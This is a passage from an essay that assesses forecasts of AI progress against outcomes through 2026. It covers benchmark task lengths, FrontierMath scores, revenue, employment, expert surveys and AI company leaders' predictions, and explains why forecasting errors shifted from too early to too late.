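| Length of software task, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| The same | Todd: 6 hours | On course |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
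| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd: $225 billion | Open, may be too high |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of contest programming problems. The task length, a measure from METR, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time.

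Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but his forecast was still off by 62 points. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also had not appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent.

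The second mistake is easier to see with odds. A score of p has odds of p/(1 − p), and when scores follow an S-shaped curve, the odds multiply by the same factor every year. Todd expected 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, so he expected the odds to rise from 0.47 to 32, a factor of 69, in about four years. The real score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent the following September, which multiplied the odds by 23 in about nine months. At that pace, the rise Todd expected over four years would take about one year.

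Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's point about feedback, since benchmark forecasters learn within months how wrong they were. But feedback did not always make forecasts accurate. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes forecasts from that January. By early March the one about software tasks already looked too conservative, and by summer so did a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though less clearly.

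Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he wrote before the end of 2026. By then, a December forecast could already have proved too low, but none could have proved too high until the year ended. Even so, the gaps on the two benchmarks are far too large for the timing to explain.

### Why the errors changed direction

Simon expected machines to do within ten years what took them forty, but the panels of the 2020s expected to wait decades for things that took three years. This reversal partly reflects who made the forecasts. The famous forecasts of the 1960s came from leaders of the field, who had reasons to be excited and an eager audience, while those of the 2020s come mostly from panels and questionnaires. Michie's respondents, the nearest thing to a panel in 1972, were much more cautious than Simon, and company leaders in the 2020s still predict advances too early, as he did.

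Alexander's fixed distances could explain more of it. Forecasters who always say twenty years will predict dates that are too early while progress is slow and too late once it is fast. Progress was slow at first because the combinatorial explosion held back the early programs, but since about 2012 developers have fairly steadily improved results by using more computing and data.

Forecasters also misjudged what kind of work mathematics would require. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which people can schedule, from "insight", which they cannot. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought its age hinted that nobody was close to a proof. Researchers seem to have thought about mathematics this way for another decade. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, longer than for any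 other milestone. Asked which occupation machines would take over last, they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers in which the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, later than the 2023 estimate.

OpenAI solved one of these problems in September 2026, 28 years before that date. Mathematicians had needed insight to solve such problems, but a company could now get the equivalent by running thousands of agents or prompting one model with thousands of questions, and people can schedule that work.

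### Benchmarks, use and jobs

Forecasts were far too low for benchmarks, moderately low for revenue and the share of work done with AI, and about right for the whole economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that the people who predicted rapid technical progress were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are.

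Forecasts about particular occupations have tended to come too early, much as in the 1960s. Car executives promised driverless cars years before anyone could ride in one, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists. In a June 2026 interview, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton said he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and only read scans. The survey's two questions reveal a similar mistake, since people forecast an earlier date when they picture the task than when they picture the whole job. For radiologists, the later date has been more accurate so far.

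Forecasters' good record on the economy is weaker evidence of skill than it appears. "No large change" is the right forecast in most years for most things, so a panel can score well with it and still miss the year when a large change comes. To show any understanding of how AI capability affects employment, a forecaster would have had to say how much capability must rise before employment changed, and the scored questions did not cover that.

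### Trends, experts and company leaders

The software-task question allows a fairly direct comparison between experts and a simple trend. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its 80 percent task length at about 25 minutes. On METR's long-run trend, the length doubled about every seven months. On the faster trend since 2024, it doubled about every four. The end of 2026 was 16 months away:

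| Method | Doublings in 16 months | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 2.3 | 2 hours |
| Recent trend | 4 | 6.7 hours |
| Most forecasters | 2.8 | 3 hours |
| Todd | 3.8 | 6 hours |

Most forecasters chose a number between the two trends, nearer the slow one. Models reached three hours in April, earlier than even the fast trend implied. Anyone who had simply extended a line through the latest points, without any opinion about AI, would have been more accurate. But it is hard to know which points to use. Someone who did this for MATH in 2021 would not have predicted Minerva's score, and Kurzweil's extrapolation of computing prices to 2045 assumed a speed-up that did not happen.

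Before AI solved its first Millennium problem, forecasters had no trend of solved problems to extend, and expert judgement did badly. In late 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of the LEAP experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

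Leaders of AI companies know about unreleased models, but they also have shares to sell, which gives them an incentive to predict fast progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That was wrong for programmers in general, but by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expect in six months will take six to eighteen months.

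Their most important forecast is still unresolved. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the LEAP experts do. He also reports that the average expert gives rapid progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now explains that panellists were predicting what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest to reality. Someone certain of moderate progress might still expect 23 percent of their colleagues to call it rapid, so the figure cannot be read as the probability of rapid progress.

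Nobody has tested Todd's rule on forecasts longer than about a year and a half. If it held for longer ones, a leader's 2025 forecast that human-level AI was four years away would imply arrival between 2029 and 2037.
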